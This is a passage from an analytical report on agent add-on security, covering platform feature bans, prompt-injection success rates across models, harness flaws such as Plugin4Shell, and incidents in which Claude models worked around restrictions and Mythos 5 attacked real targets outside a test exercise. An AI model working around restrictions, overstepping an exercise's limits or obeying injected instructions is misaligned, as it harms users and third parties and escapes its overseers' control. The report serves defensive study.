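Control over updates is weaker. Orca Security examined a skills platform on which the update command refreshed every skill at once, and users could not pin a skill to a version or review changes first. The platform also kept showing a skill's old, clean audit result until its next scan, which could be weeks away. If a user installed a skill with the same name as one they already had, the new skill replaced the old one without warning. An attacker could use this to replace a well-known skill without breaking into anyone's account.

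Add-ons distributed through npm can use its protections. A company that runs a local MCP server from an npm package can pin its version and set a cooldown, and the server's author can turn on trusted and staged publishing. Skills hosted in GitHub projects have no such registry between author and user.

So far, users seem to build their own cooldowns for skills. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small company called Workloft did this in December 2026, after reading about a campaign that spread through imitations of coding skills. None of the 60 skills, plugins and MCP packages on its main agent machine had been fully pinned. A short script now records a hash of each one, checks them all daily in about six seconds and does not accept a changed one for 14 days unless someone gives a written reason. It caught all ten cases in a test, including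 a single line added to a skill's instructions. The test was small and the company designed it, but detecting any change is far easier than judging whether a change is malicious.

To offer the same protection, a marketplace would first need to record when it detected each new version of a skill. npm records when it receives each version, and a cooldown counts from then. A skill on GitHub has only the dates in its project history, which its author can set to anything. Dependabot has a related weakness with add-ons for GitHub's build system, because it counts from the date of the underlying code change. A version written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown immediately.

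Neither pinning nor a cooldown works when there is no version to hold back, as with the accountant's remote calendar connector or the page behind AIR's skill. Skill authors could avoid part of the problem by including the documentation in the skill's folder, where a hash would cover it, and a harness could refuse to fetch instructions from addresses the user has not approved. For a remote server, the remaining protection is to limit what the agent will do with the text it returns.

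## What is gained when a platform removes a risky feature?

When a platform removes a dangerous feature, or keeps it off until a user turns it on, it doesn't have to judge which add-ons are malicious, which is the part of review that stores find hardest. With scanning and cooldowns, the platform leaves the feature in place and tries to catch the people who misuse it. But removing a feature also takes it away from honest developers, and attackers may find another way to do the same thing.

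### Macros in Office documents

The best evidence on what attackers do after a platform removes a risky feature comes from email attachments. For years, criminals emailed Office documents containing malicious macros, which are small programs, and persuaded recipients to enable them. Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older type of Excel macro by default. In February 2022 it announced the same for VBA macros, the main type, in files from the internet. Some customers complained, and Microsoft reversed the VBA block in July 2022 but restored it the same month, as The Record reported.

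Attackers adapted within months. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), the use of macro attachments in email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns with Windows shortcuts or container files (which hold other files, such as ISO disk images and RAR archives) rose by nearly 175%. Microsoft had not finished the rollout by June, so some attackers probably switched because of the announcement alone. Wixey, of the security company Sophos, observed a similar shift.

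Containers let attackers get around the block. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and Office refuses to run macros in a marked document. When someone downloads a container, Windows marks the container but not the document inside it, so Office doesn't block the document's macros, though the recipient still has to enable them. A container can also hold a malicious program that doesn't need macros.

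The two percentages are measured from different starting counts, so they don't show whether the total number of campaigns fell. The total would have stayed the same if attackers had begun with about 38 container and shortcut campaigns for every 100 macro campaigns. The counts are also fairly small. Computer Weekly gives just under 70 VBA macro campaigns in October 2021 and about 21 in June 2022. Proofpoint counted campaigns rather than infected computers, and notes that one large criminal group can noticeably change its figures.

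By 2023 the macro route had almost closed. IBM (2024) recorded 93% less spam with malicious VBA documents than in the year before, and almost none after March. Several of the replacements had also faded by then:

| Method | When attackers used it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO disk images | Use rose by more than 150% between October 2021 and June 2022 | Only 3% of container and archive attachments in 2023 |
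| HTML attachments that assemble malware in the browser | 2022 and early 2023 | Down 96% in 2023 |
| OneNote attachments | Large campaigns in early 2023 | Very few after March; Microsoft blocked dangerous embedded files in April |
| Links, and PDFs that contain links | Increasingly in 2023 | No general block, because ordinary email is full of both |

IBM attributes the decline of disk images to email filters, which can treat them as suspicious because people rarely have a good reason to email one. But a company that blocked all links and PDFs could hardly use email, so attackers tend to end up using features that nobody can remove. Microsoft (2026) still saw phishing operators switching between PDF and Word attachments in the spring of 2026.

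The macro block probably still reduced harm. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals who used to rely on one predictable method and now constantly test new ones, which takes time and skill. They have not found a reliable replacement. However, Proofpoint's figures cover the methods used in malicious emails, not the number of people infected.

Some attackers have stopped relying on attachments. In the ClickFix technique, they use a web page to get visitors to run a command, supposedly to fix a problem. SC Media, citing Microsoft's 2025 report, puts ClickFix at 47% of initial break-ins, ahead of phishing at 35%. But Microsoft also reports that its incident responders traced 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering of any kind, so ClickFix's share depends greatly on which attacks are counted. The ClawHavoc attackers used much the same trick on people who installed agent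 skills.

### Text messages and call logs on Android

Banks and other services often send one-time login codes by text, so an app that can read texts can help a thief get into accounts. Bankhead (2018), a director at Google Play, announced in October that only the user's chosen texting app could read texts, and only the chosen calling app could read call logs. Other developers could use narrower tools, including one that lets an app confirm a phone number by text.

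Ahn (2020) reports in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* that the number of apps with access to texts and call logs then fell by 98%. The remaining apps needed this access for their main function. The drop is only indirect evidence of less theft, because nearly all the apps that lost access may have been harmless. Thieves who lost access might also get the codes some other way.

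In June 2019, the security company ESET found the first known malware to do this (ESET, 2019). The apps imitated BtcTurk, a Turkish cryptocurrency exchange, and asked for permission to read the phone's notifications. They displayed a fake login form, sent the password to the attacker, and then copied the one-time code from the text message's notification. They could also dismiss the notification so the victim never saw it.

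This method was weaker because it revealed only the part of a message that fitted in the notification. It also exposed some codes sent by email, which permission to read texts had never done. ESET reported the first app after a little over 50 installations and the second after fewer than 50, so this particular shift to a new method was tiny. ESET credits Google's rule with taking the easier method away from password-stealing apps. The number of thefts this prevented is unknown.

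Legitimate apps also lost features. Google at first refused an exemption to Tasker, which automates actions on a phone. After Tasker's developer published the refusal, Google created an exemption category for task automation, 9to5Google reported. Many smaller apps that seemed to qualify did not get exemptions, according to Android Police (2019). ACR Call Recorder could no longer match recordings to phone numbers, according to XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions*. ESET (2018) complained that Google refused an exemption even for its anti-theft app, which used text messages to protect stolen phones that had no internet connection.

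Cerberus, another anti-theft app, lost a similar feature. Its release notes, reproduced on APKMirror, told users to restore it by updating from the developer's website. The rule thus encouraged some people to install apps from outside Google Play, which is much riskier.

But Cerberus also appears in a study of stalkerware, software that people use to spy on their partners. *Catch Me If You Scan*, by Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, examined 82 versions of apps from four such product families. The versions of Cerberus offered on its website kept their access to texts, and by 2024 they could also record what the user typed. The version that returned to Google Play in 2023 had neither ability. The same text-message feature could help an owner find a lost phone or an abuser read a partner's messages, so Google could not remove one use without removing the other.

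Vijay and colleagues conclude that Google's policies "displace rather than eliminate" such abuse. For the text-message rule, only Cerberus clearly fits this description:

- **Cerberus** left Google Play and kept the feature on its website.
- **mLite** stayed on Google Play and removed the feature, though 11 months late. Its sister product, mSpy, kept it outside the store.
- **TheTruthSpy** had never been on Google Play, so the rule did not affect it.
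- **TrackView** had never needed access to texts or call logs.

The evidence of displacement is stronger for Google's outright ban on stalkerware in 2020. After TrackView was removed from Google Play in late 2021, its developer split the product into a harmless-looking viewer, which the store offers, and the part that spies on the other phone, which users get from the developer's website. Vijay and colleagues also cite the antivirus company Avast, which recorded a 239% rise in stalkerware encounters between 2020 and 2023. A rise that large suggests the ban did not solve the problem, although encounters might have risen more without it.

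### Chrome's restrictions on extensions

Chrome once accepted extensions from anywhere. Malicious programs on Windows exploited this by installing extensions without the user's approval, for example to replace the page that opens in a new tab. *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions*, a Google announcement, calls this a leading cause of complaints from Windows users. In May 2014 Google began requiring extensions on Windows to come from its own store.

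*Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Leichtling, 2015) reports that requests for help with uninstalling unwanted extensions then fell by 75%. These requests are a much more direct measure of harm than a count of permissions, because each came from someone with an actual problem. They also seem to include requests about extensions from the store, so the total would not have fallen if unwanted extensions had simply moved there. But people ask for help only with problems they notice, and many malicious extensions of those years made money by tracking users, which is easy to miss.

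Google had exempted Chrome's developer channel, an early-release version of the browser, so that developers could opt out. Malware began switching victims to that channel and installing its extensions there. Google ended this exemption on Windows in May 2015 and planned to extend the rule to Macs by July. It kept exceptions for developers testing their own extensions and for companies managing their employees' browsers.

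A later restriction, in Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, requires an extension to include all the code it runs. Under the older format, an extension could download more code from a server after review, so reviewers would never see it. TechRadar's *A host of malicious Google Chrome extensions with 75 million installs* describes a PDF tool that took advantage of this. Its hidden code let an outside server insert any script into any website the user visited. Google removed the tool and 33 other extensions.

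Under the new format, Manifest V3, ad blockers could no longer use their own code to inspect and block web requests. Instead, they had to give Chrome a set of rules to apply. The developer of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, offers a less capable version for the new format.

It is unclear whether the ban on remote code reduced the number of malicious extensions. Google (2024) reported that less than 1% of installations from its store in 2024 included malware, but it published this in June, when it was only beginning to disable the older format, and gave no earlier figure for comparison. Malicious extensions have continued to appear, and *Security researchers discovered malicious Chrome extensions* (Brinkmann, 2025) reports a group of them with more than 2.3 million installations. This is far below 75 million, but two discoveries by different people cannot establish a trend.

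Attackers also still have other methods under the ban. The attacker who took over Cyberhaven's extension put the malicious code in the package itself, and Google approved it. An extension can also download data, such as a list of websites, that determines when the code already in its package acts.

This last gap would be much wider for agent skills. In a browser, downloaded text does nothing until code acts on it, so Google can ban downloaded code and still allow downloaded text. But an agent may follow instructions in any text it reads, so a marketplace that wanted the same protection would have to stop skills from sending agents to outside pages. That would break every skill that relies on online documentation.

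### Install scripts in npm 12

The Shai-Hulud worm relied on scripts that npm ran when someone installed a package. Nearly every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026). Version 12 of npm, which GitHub released on 8 July 2026, skips these scripts unless the developer has approved them.

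According to GitHub (2026), a command lists the packages with scripts waiting to run, and the developer allows or denies each one. npm saves these decisions in a project file that the team can share. By default, npm 12 also refuses packages directly from Git projects or web addresses instead of the registry. One Git-based method could run code even for users who had switched scripts off.

Before npm 12 was released, attackers had found a way to avoid using install scripts. A package that contains a binding.gyp file makes npm compile code during installation, even if the package lists no script. The Miasma malware used this to evade scanners that looked only for scripts. npm 12 also blocks this compilation by default.

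Some legitimate packages need these steps. The image-processing package sharp has to compile code, and the testing tool Playwright downloads a browser. If a developer hasn't approved a package that needs compiling, npm displays a warning but completes the installation, and the program fails later when it tries to use the missing part. An optional setting makes npm stop with an error instead.

Developers will have to approve some scripts, and npm gives them little help in judging which are safe. The approval list shows the command each script runs, but not whether the script reads passwords or contacts a server. Android users usually approved requests they only partly understood, and busy developers may do the same. Gooding notes that the protection covers only packages the user has not already approved, so a package with an approved script remains a good target for a thief.

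The first attacks since npm 12's release give mixed evidence about whether its protections work. On 11 July someone published a malicious version of jscrambler, a package for protecting JavaScript code. Its installation script stole cloud passwords and the settings files of AI coding tools. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes the attack as bypassing npm's new protections. But npm 12 skips such scripts by default, so the attack probably worked mainly on people with older versions. Many people will keep those versions for a while, because npm comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and in July GitHub was still hoping to add npm 12 to existing Node.js releases.

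By September there was also a case of malware that did not need installation scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads whose malicious code ran only when a program used the package. npm 12 does not protect against this. But one package does not establish that attackers are switching to runtime code, especially since event-stream hid malicious code there years earlier and postmark-mcp did so months earlier. Testing for a switch would require counting malicious packages by method before and after July.

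Even if attackers move their malicious code from install scripts into the package itself, it will run on fewer machines. An install script runs on every machine that installs the package, including build servers that may hold publishing credentials, while code in the package runs only when someone uses it. This could slow a worm, though most developers soon run what they install.

GitHub is also restricting the tokens that let automated systems publish packages without a second login factor. The Hacker News (2026) reports that from January 2027 these tokens will allow only staged publishing. The restriction matters because an attacker who moves malicious code out of the install script still needs a way to publish it.

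### Identity checks for Android developers

Google's newest restriction takes away Android developers' anonymity. Since 30 September 2026, phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have accepted apps from participating stores only if the developer has proved their identity to Google and registered the app. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the rule applies to certified Android devices running Android 7 or later. In January 2027, Google will start extending it worldwide, first to seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and then to all other sources over several months.

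People can still install an unregistered app, but Google has made this deliberately slow. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps. The user turns on a setting in the developer menu, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Someone who uses Android's developer tools to install an app from a computer does not have to wait.

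The delay is meant to stop scams in which a caller frightens a victim into installing a malicious app. It forces the caller to hang up and try again the next day, when the victim may have calmed down or asked a relative. It should work less well against stalkerware, because an abusive partner who can unlock the phone can complete the steps in person, though they would need to get hold of the phone twice.

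In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents called the new process overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of an Android news site who choose to vote are hardly typical users. Google has made some concessions to small developers. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

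Google also points out that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installations. This suggests that few users will notice the change, but a few popular apps account for most installations, so the change could still affect thousands of small apps in the remaining 1%.

There are no published results yet on infections or fraud. Identity checks could make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name. But they don't show what an app does, and an attacker can steal a verified developer's account or pay someone else to register.

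Because the rollout is gradual, Google could measure the rule's effect by comparing fraud and infections in the four countries with those in similar countries that do not yet have the rule. The comparison would be more useful once the rule covers apps that people download from the web, since the stores in the first stage already review their apps.

### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI has already closed one marketplace for AI add-ons. In March 2023, it launched plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services to fetch current information or take actions for the user. A user could enable up to three at once, and ChatGPT determined when to use them. MIT Sloan warned its students and staff that OpenAI did not itself verify the outside services. The store eventually offered just over 1,000 plugins, according to Techopedia.

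In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal and colleagues systematically listed possible attacks on a platform with third-party plugins, then examined OpenAI's plugins for them. They found numerous plugins that could carry out these attacks, and they called OpenAI's review process "frail". Their study, like those that counted risky patterns in agent skills, measured the potential for harm and did not establish that any plugin had harmed users.

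OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. It attributed the decision to the popularity of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users and companies can build and share, and did not cite security as a reason.

GPTs kept the capability that had made plugins risky. Their builders can add "actions", which connect a GPT to an outside service much as plugins did. That service could still receive information from a conversation and return text containing hostile instructions. Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reported that, when OpenAI introduced GPTs, one of its staff hinted that plugins would eventually become actions. The new store was also far larger, with more than 3 million GPTs by Techopedia's count, though many probably had no actions.

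OpenAI later added more ways to connect outside services. In 2025 it adopted the Model Context Protocol and introduced connectors, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, a history of the product by the software company Drag. By October 2026, ChatGPT's release notes were using the name "plugins" again (OpenAI, 2026). These later systems may have better permissions and review than the original plugins, but closing the first store did not cause any such improvement. A count of plugins would have fallen from about 1,000 to zero in April 2024, while the number of outside services that ChatGPT could contact probably grew.

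## How much can the model itself prevent?

Whatever a platform removes, an agent still has to read outside text, some of which may contain hostile instructions. The model may then continue the user's task or follow the attacker. Labs try to reduce the chance that it follows the attacker through training and filters, and a company that rents a model benefits from the training without doing any extra work.

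### Instructions and data in one text

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and a badly written program would run it. Developers solved this by having the program send its own command separately from the form's contents, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

A language model has no such second channel. The harness labels each part of the prompt with its role, but the labels are in the same sequence of text as everything else. The model has learned from examples to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing enforces this tendency.

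Users often want an agent to act on requests in outside material, so a blanket ban on following them would not work. If a client emails an accountant for a copy of his last invoice, she expects her agent to prepare one. But a stranger could send the same request. The model has to judge what the accountant would want, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Such errors can cause harm even when the user does nothing. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data.

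### Training and filtering

A lab can train a model against prompt injection by giving it tasks in which a tool returns text containing a hostile instruction, then rewarding it for ignoring the instruction and finishing the user's task. The lab needs a steady supply of attacks, because a model that has seen only a few kinds may learn to recognise only those.

The same problem affects testing. In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 by placing known attacks in the output of connectors and other tools. By July 2026, its latest models did so well on the commonly used tests that the results were no longer informative. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's response, a model trained to find new attacks. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender practise against each other, and each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. OpenAI uses it to find and fix weaknesses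 before a wider release. It produces far more attacks than human testers could write, but a person may still think of one it never tried.

Filters are separate programs that look for hostile text before the model reads it, or for suspicious actions before the harness carries them out. A company with its own harness doesn't necessarily get the filters that a lab runs in the lab's products. A success rate that a lab measured with safeguards on applies to a third party's agent only if that agent has the same safeguards.

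### Success rates in 2026

Labs run separate tests for direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, and indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as web pages and tool output. The accountant mostly has to worry about indirect attacks, because strangers can email her assistant but cannot type into her chat.

Models resist direct attacks much better than indirect ones. In October 2026, according to Cross, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of the latter succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

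Anthropic has reported lower attack success rates for coding. Its system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card. The attackers adapted their methods and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company.

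The best comparison of the newest models is *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor. It takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and adds attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's researchers have found in real use. It tests whether the attacker can achieve a serious aim, such as stealing data or deploying ransomware. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort and labels the results "k=5", which probably means five runs of each case.

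| Model | Tester | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Indirect | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Indirect | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Adaptive, on coding tasks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Adaptive, on coding tasks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor | Generated from real cases, on office tasks | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | The same | 10.0% |
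| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | The same | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor | The same | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | The same | 2.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, and PromptArmor's attack success rate for it is almost nine times OpenAI's. Both rates can be correct, because a success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model. PromptArmor sells protection and promotes its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it has reason to choose attacks that work, though a real attacker would choose them too.

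Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and most show progress. PromptArmor's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which fits OpenAI's own finding that Astra is significantly more robust. xAI's Grok went from 91.4% in version 4.5 to 33.3% in version 4.7. But newer models are not always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a rate of 50.0%, compared with 31.4% for Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released more than three months earlier.

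The order of the leading models is uncertain. PromptArmor's percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model, which would make Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% equal to five successful attacks. The margins of error for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, may also differ from GPT-6 Astra.

### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

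1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 2.87% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Sol, 24 attempts give an even chance, and sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the formula, the attacker's chance of success should have reached 79% after eight attempts and near certainty well before 200, but it was only 78.6% after 200. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack, so early attempts succeeded, while in others every attempt failed. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same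 model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards.

Dependence between attempts can also help an attacker, who can improve the next attempt if they can see why the last one failed. The formula then underestimates the danger. But a service that detects repeated attacks can block the sender before the hundredth attempt.

An average rate also doesn't show how successes are distributed. A rate of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. The second case is worse, because an attacker can search for the attack that works and use only that. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger claims to have found an attack that works 80% of the time against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 only 10.0%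 of the time. The two figures are compatible, since Rehberger was measuring one attack he had developed for one product.

If an attacker sends one hostile email to 10,000 people whose assistants each have a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 100, whether or not the assistants fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the actual number is more likely to be far from 100. Nearly all widely used agents run on models from three companies, so the same email may fail almost everywhere or work on thousands of people at once.

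### Varying the model and the harness separately

All these rates describe a model in some harness, and testing a single combination cannot show how much each part contributed. Island's *The Harness Dilemma* (2026) summarises two studies that varied them separately and seem to disagree. (Island sells software for controlling what agents do at work, so it has an interest in the harness.)

In the ALE-Claw study, agents worked on long computer tasks with nobody attacking them, and the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness.

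Lasso Security, another vendor, ran a thousand attacks with five models and two off-the-shelf harnesses, keeping the prompt, tools, targets and scoring the same. The harnesses had similar average success rates, at 21% and 19%. But in 43 of the 100 combinations of model and mission, one harness succeeded at least once and the other never did.

The count of 43 is weak evidence that the harness had an effect, because chance alone could produce a similar number. If Lasso divided its attacks evenly, each pairing had five attempts per harness. Suppose the two harnesses were identical and every attempt had a 20% chance of success. Five attempts would then produce at least one success 67% of the time, and the harnesses would disagree in about 44 of 100 pairings by chance. Real missions vary in difficulty, which would make chance disagreements rarer, so the harness may still have had some effect.

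The results for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are harder to explain by chance. In one harness it extracted the target's hidden instructions 44% of the time and obtained harmful content 17% of the time. In the other, the rates were 4% and 50%. Island attributes the reversal to the different wording each harness put around the model. In Lasso's most dramatic result, one model went from 1% to 24% when the harness changed, but Lasso traced this to a bug in translating between two protocols.

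The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because the harness made little difference on average in Lasso's study as well. ALE-Claw measured how well agents do ordinary work, whereas Lasso apparently used its agents as the attackers, so its rates show how well a model and harness can break into another system. Neither study measured how well an agent resists an attack.

Lasso found that heavily tuned commercial models barely changed between harnesses. Their training may make them less sensitive to wording, which would help companies that build on them. But a model that refuses to attack in one harness will probably refuse in another, which would produce the same result.

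A company choosing a harness would learn more from an experiment that sent the same injected text to the same model in several harnesses and counted the completed thefts. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 are a step toward this, showing that the success rate against the same model ranged from zero to 78.6% after 200 attempts, depending on the setting.

### Harm without an attacker

A model that resisted every injection could still do harm on its own. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

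A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it usually did, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

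AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Teaching a model to recognise harm may therefore not be enough to stop it from causing harm. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

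The model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, which is far above most of the injection rates for leading models. An email assistant is unlikely to misbehave that often, since the model in the exercise had its safeguards off and was asked to break into a network. The behaviour in Anthropic's own report is closer to everyday use, because ordinary agents also run into restrictions while trying to finish a task. For example, an assistant that cannot open a client's file might look for another copy when it should ask the accountant.

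Both organisations responded by changing the environment. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic can retrain the model, but that takes time and might not work. An agent without a connection, however, cannot reach a real website, whatever it concludes about the people there.

### What a better model can and cannot fix

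The best argument for concentrating on the model is that a more resistant one benefits every company that switches to it, including those that have never thought about prompt injection. A company that repairs its own harness protects only its own customers. If the drop from 33.3% to 7.6% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra carried over to real attacks, switching from Sol to Astra would prevent more than three-quarters of the attacks that now succeed against an agent.

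Preventing some failures also requires judgement that a fixed rule can't supply. A better model might notice that the accountant's request to delete emails was ambiguous and ask what she meant.

Users and developers may use up part of this gain by giving agents more freedom. Anthropic recently made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and Willison observes that the company relies heavily on it to protect users from prompt injection. If attacks succeed a quarter as often against a new model, but users let it handle four times as much untrusted material without supervision, the number of successful attacks stays about the same.

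Improving the model helps least against harmful code that runs outside the model's control. The clearest example is the postmark-mcp server, which secretly copied emails to its developer, because even a perfect model would have used the server to send them. Install scripts, hooks and commands that a user pastes into a terminal also run outside the model's control. Most of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected did not depend on manipulating the model either.

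A model can give limited help against such attacks. It may warn the user about a strange "prerequisite" in a skill's setup instructions, or decline to run a script it has inspected. But it cannot inspect a remote add-on, such as the accountant's calendar connector. If the connector copied her appointments to a third party, the model would still receive the same list of free slots.

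## What goes wrong in the harness?

When an attack bypasses the model, the harness is the main defence left. It checks and runs tool calls, stores the passwords and access keys that tools need, installs add-ons, and logs what happens. Everyone who uses a product runs the same harness code, so one flaw exposes all of them, including careful users who never install anything suspicious. Fixing the flaw in a new release protects everyone who updates.

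Outsiders often cannot tell which protections a harness has. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, which gave 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, and confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of them. In 69 of the 130 pairs involving closed-source products, it could not determine whether the mechanism was present. One of the ten mechanisms, automatic approval, removes protection. Excluding it leaves 175 confirmed protections, 83 of which are off until the user turns them on.

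### Plugin4Shell

Pinning an add-on to a reviewed version protects the user only if the harness installs that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) failed to ensure this.

A marketplace pins a plugin by recording the hash of one exact snapshot of its code. The agents requested that snapshot through Git, the program that fetches the code, but never checked what they received. Git can also misinterpret the names that a project's owner gives to parts of the project. Whoever controlled a plugin's project could exploit this to deliver different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that makes the agent check the fetched snapshot against the pin and stop if they don't match.

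The attacker had to control the plugin's project, for example by being a rogue author, using a stolen account or taking over an abandoned address. The victim did not have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin installed months earlier. A daily check of installed files, like Workloft's, would probably have caught the change because it does not rely on the agent's report.

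Marketplaces could not fully fix the flaw, because the agent looks up the pinned version on the user's machine. AIR notes that a marketplace could accept plugins only from hosts that forbid the confusing names, which in practice means GitHub. This would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI, where the confusion arose in a different way.

AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

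| Agent | Response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released in June | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a new check on plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it because it is retiring the product | Google moved consumer users to another tool in June |

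Only OpenAI had publicly documented its fix. By 18 September none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, so a company that reads release notes to decide when to update would not have known that Claude Code 2.1.179 mattered for security. GitHub's documentation described pinned Copilot plugins as immune to this kind of change.

In late September, users of Copilot, Gemini CLI, or old versions of the other two agents were therefore still exposed. They could protect themselves by installing plugins only from owners they trusted, but pinning is supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

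### Recurring flaws in coding agents

Most of the flaws researchers reported in coding agents in 2025 and 2026 fall into a few classes. One is unsafe add-on loading, and Plugin4Shell is an example.

A second class of flaws comes from trusting the contents of a project. Developers often open projects that strangers wrote, and editors and agents act on some of the files inside. The security company AISLE found that links in commit messages, the notes developers attach to their changes, could run commands in Cursor, VS Code and Google's Antigravity after one click and without a warning. All three vendors have fixed this. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a weakness in the dialog Claude Code uses to ask whether a folder is trustworthy. A copied project could run code outside the sandbox after a single keypress, or with no keypress on an automated build server.

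Some agents also obey a project's own Git settings, which can name a program to run. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that the attack works when someone shares the project as a folder, for instance in a zip file. The researchers who found the flaw recommend that agent makers neutralise those settings whenever the harness runs Git in the background. Attackers already exploit project files. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file in a fake coding challenge and links it to an attacker it tracks.

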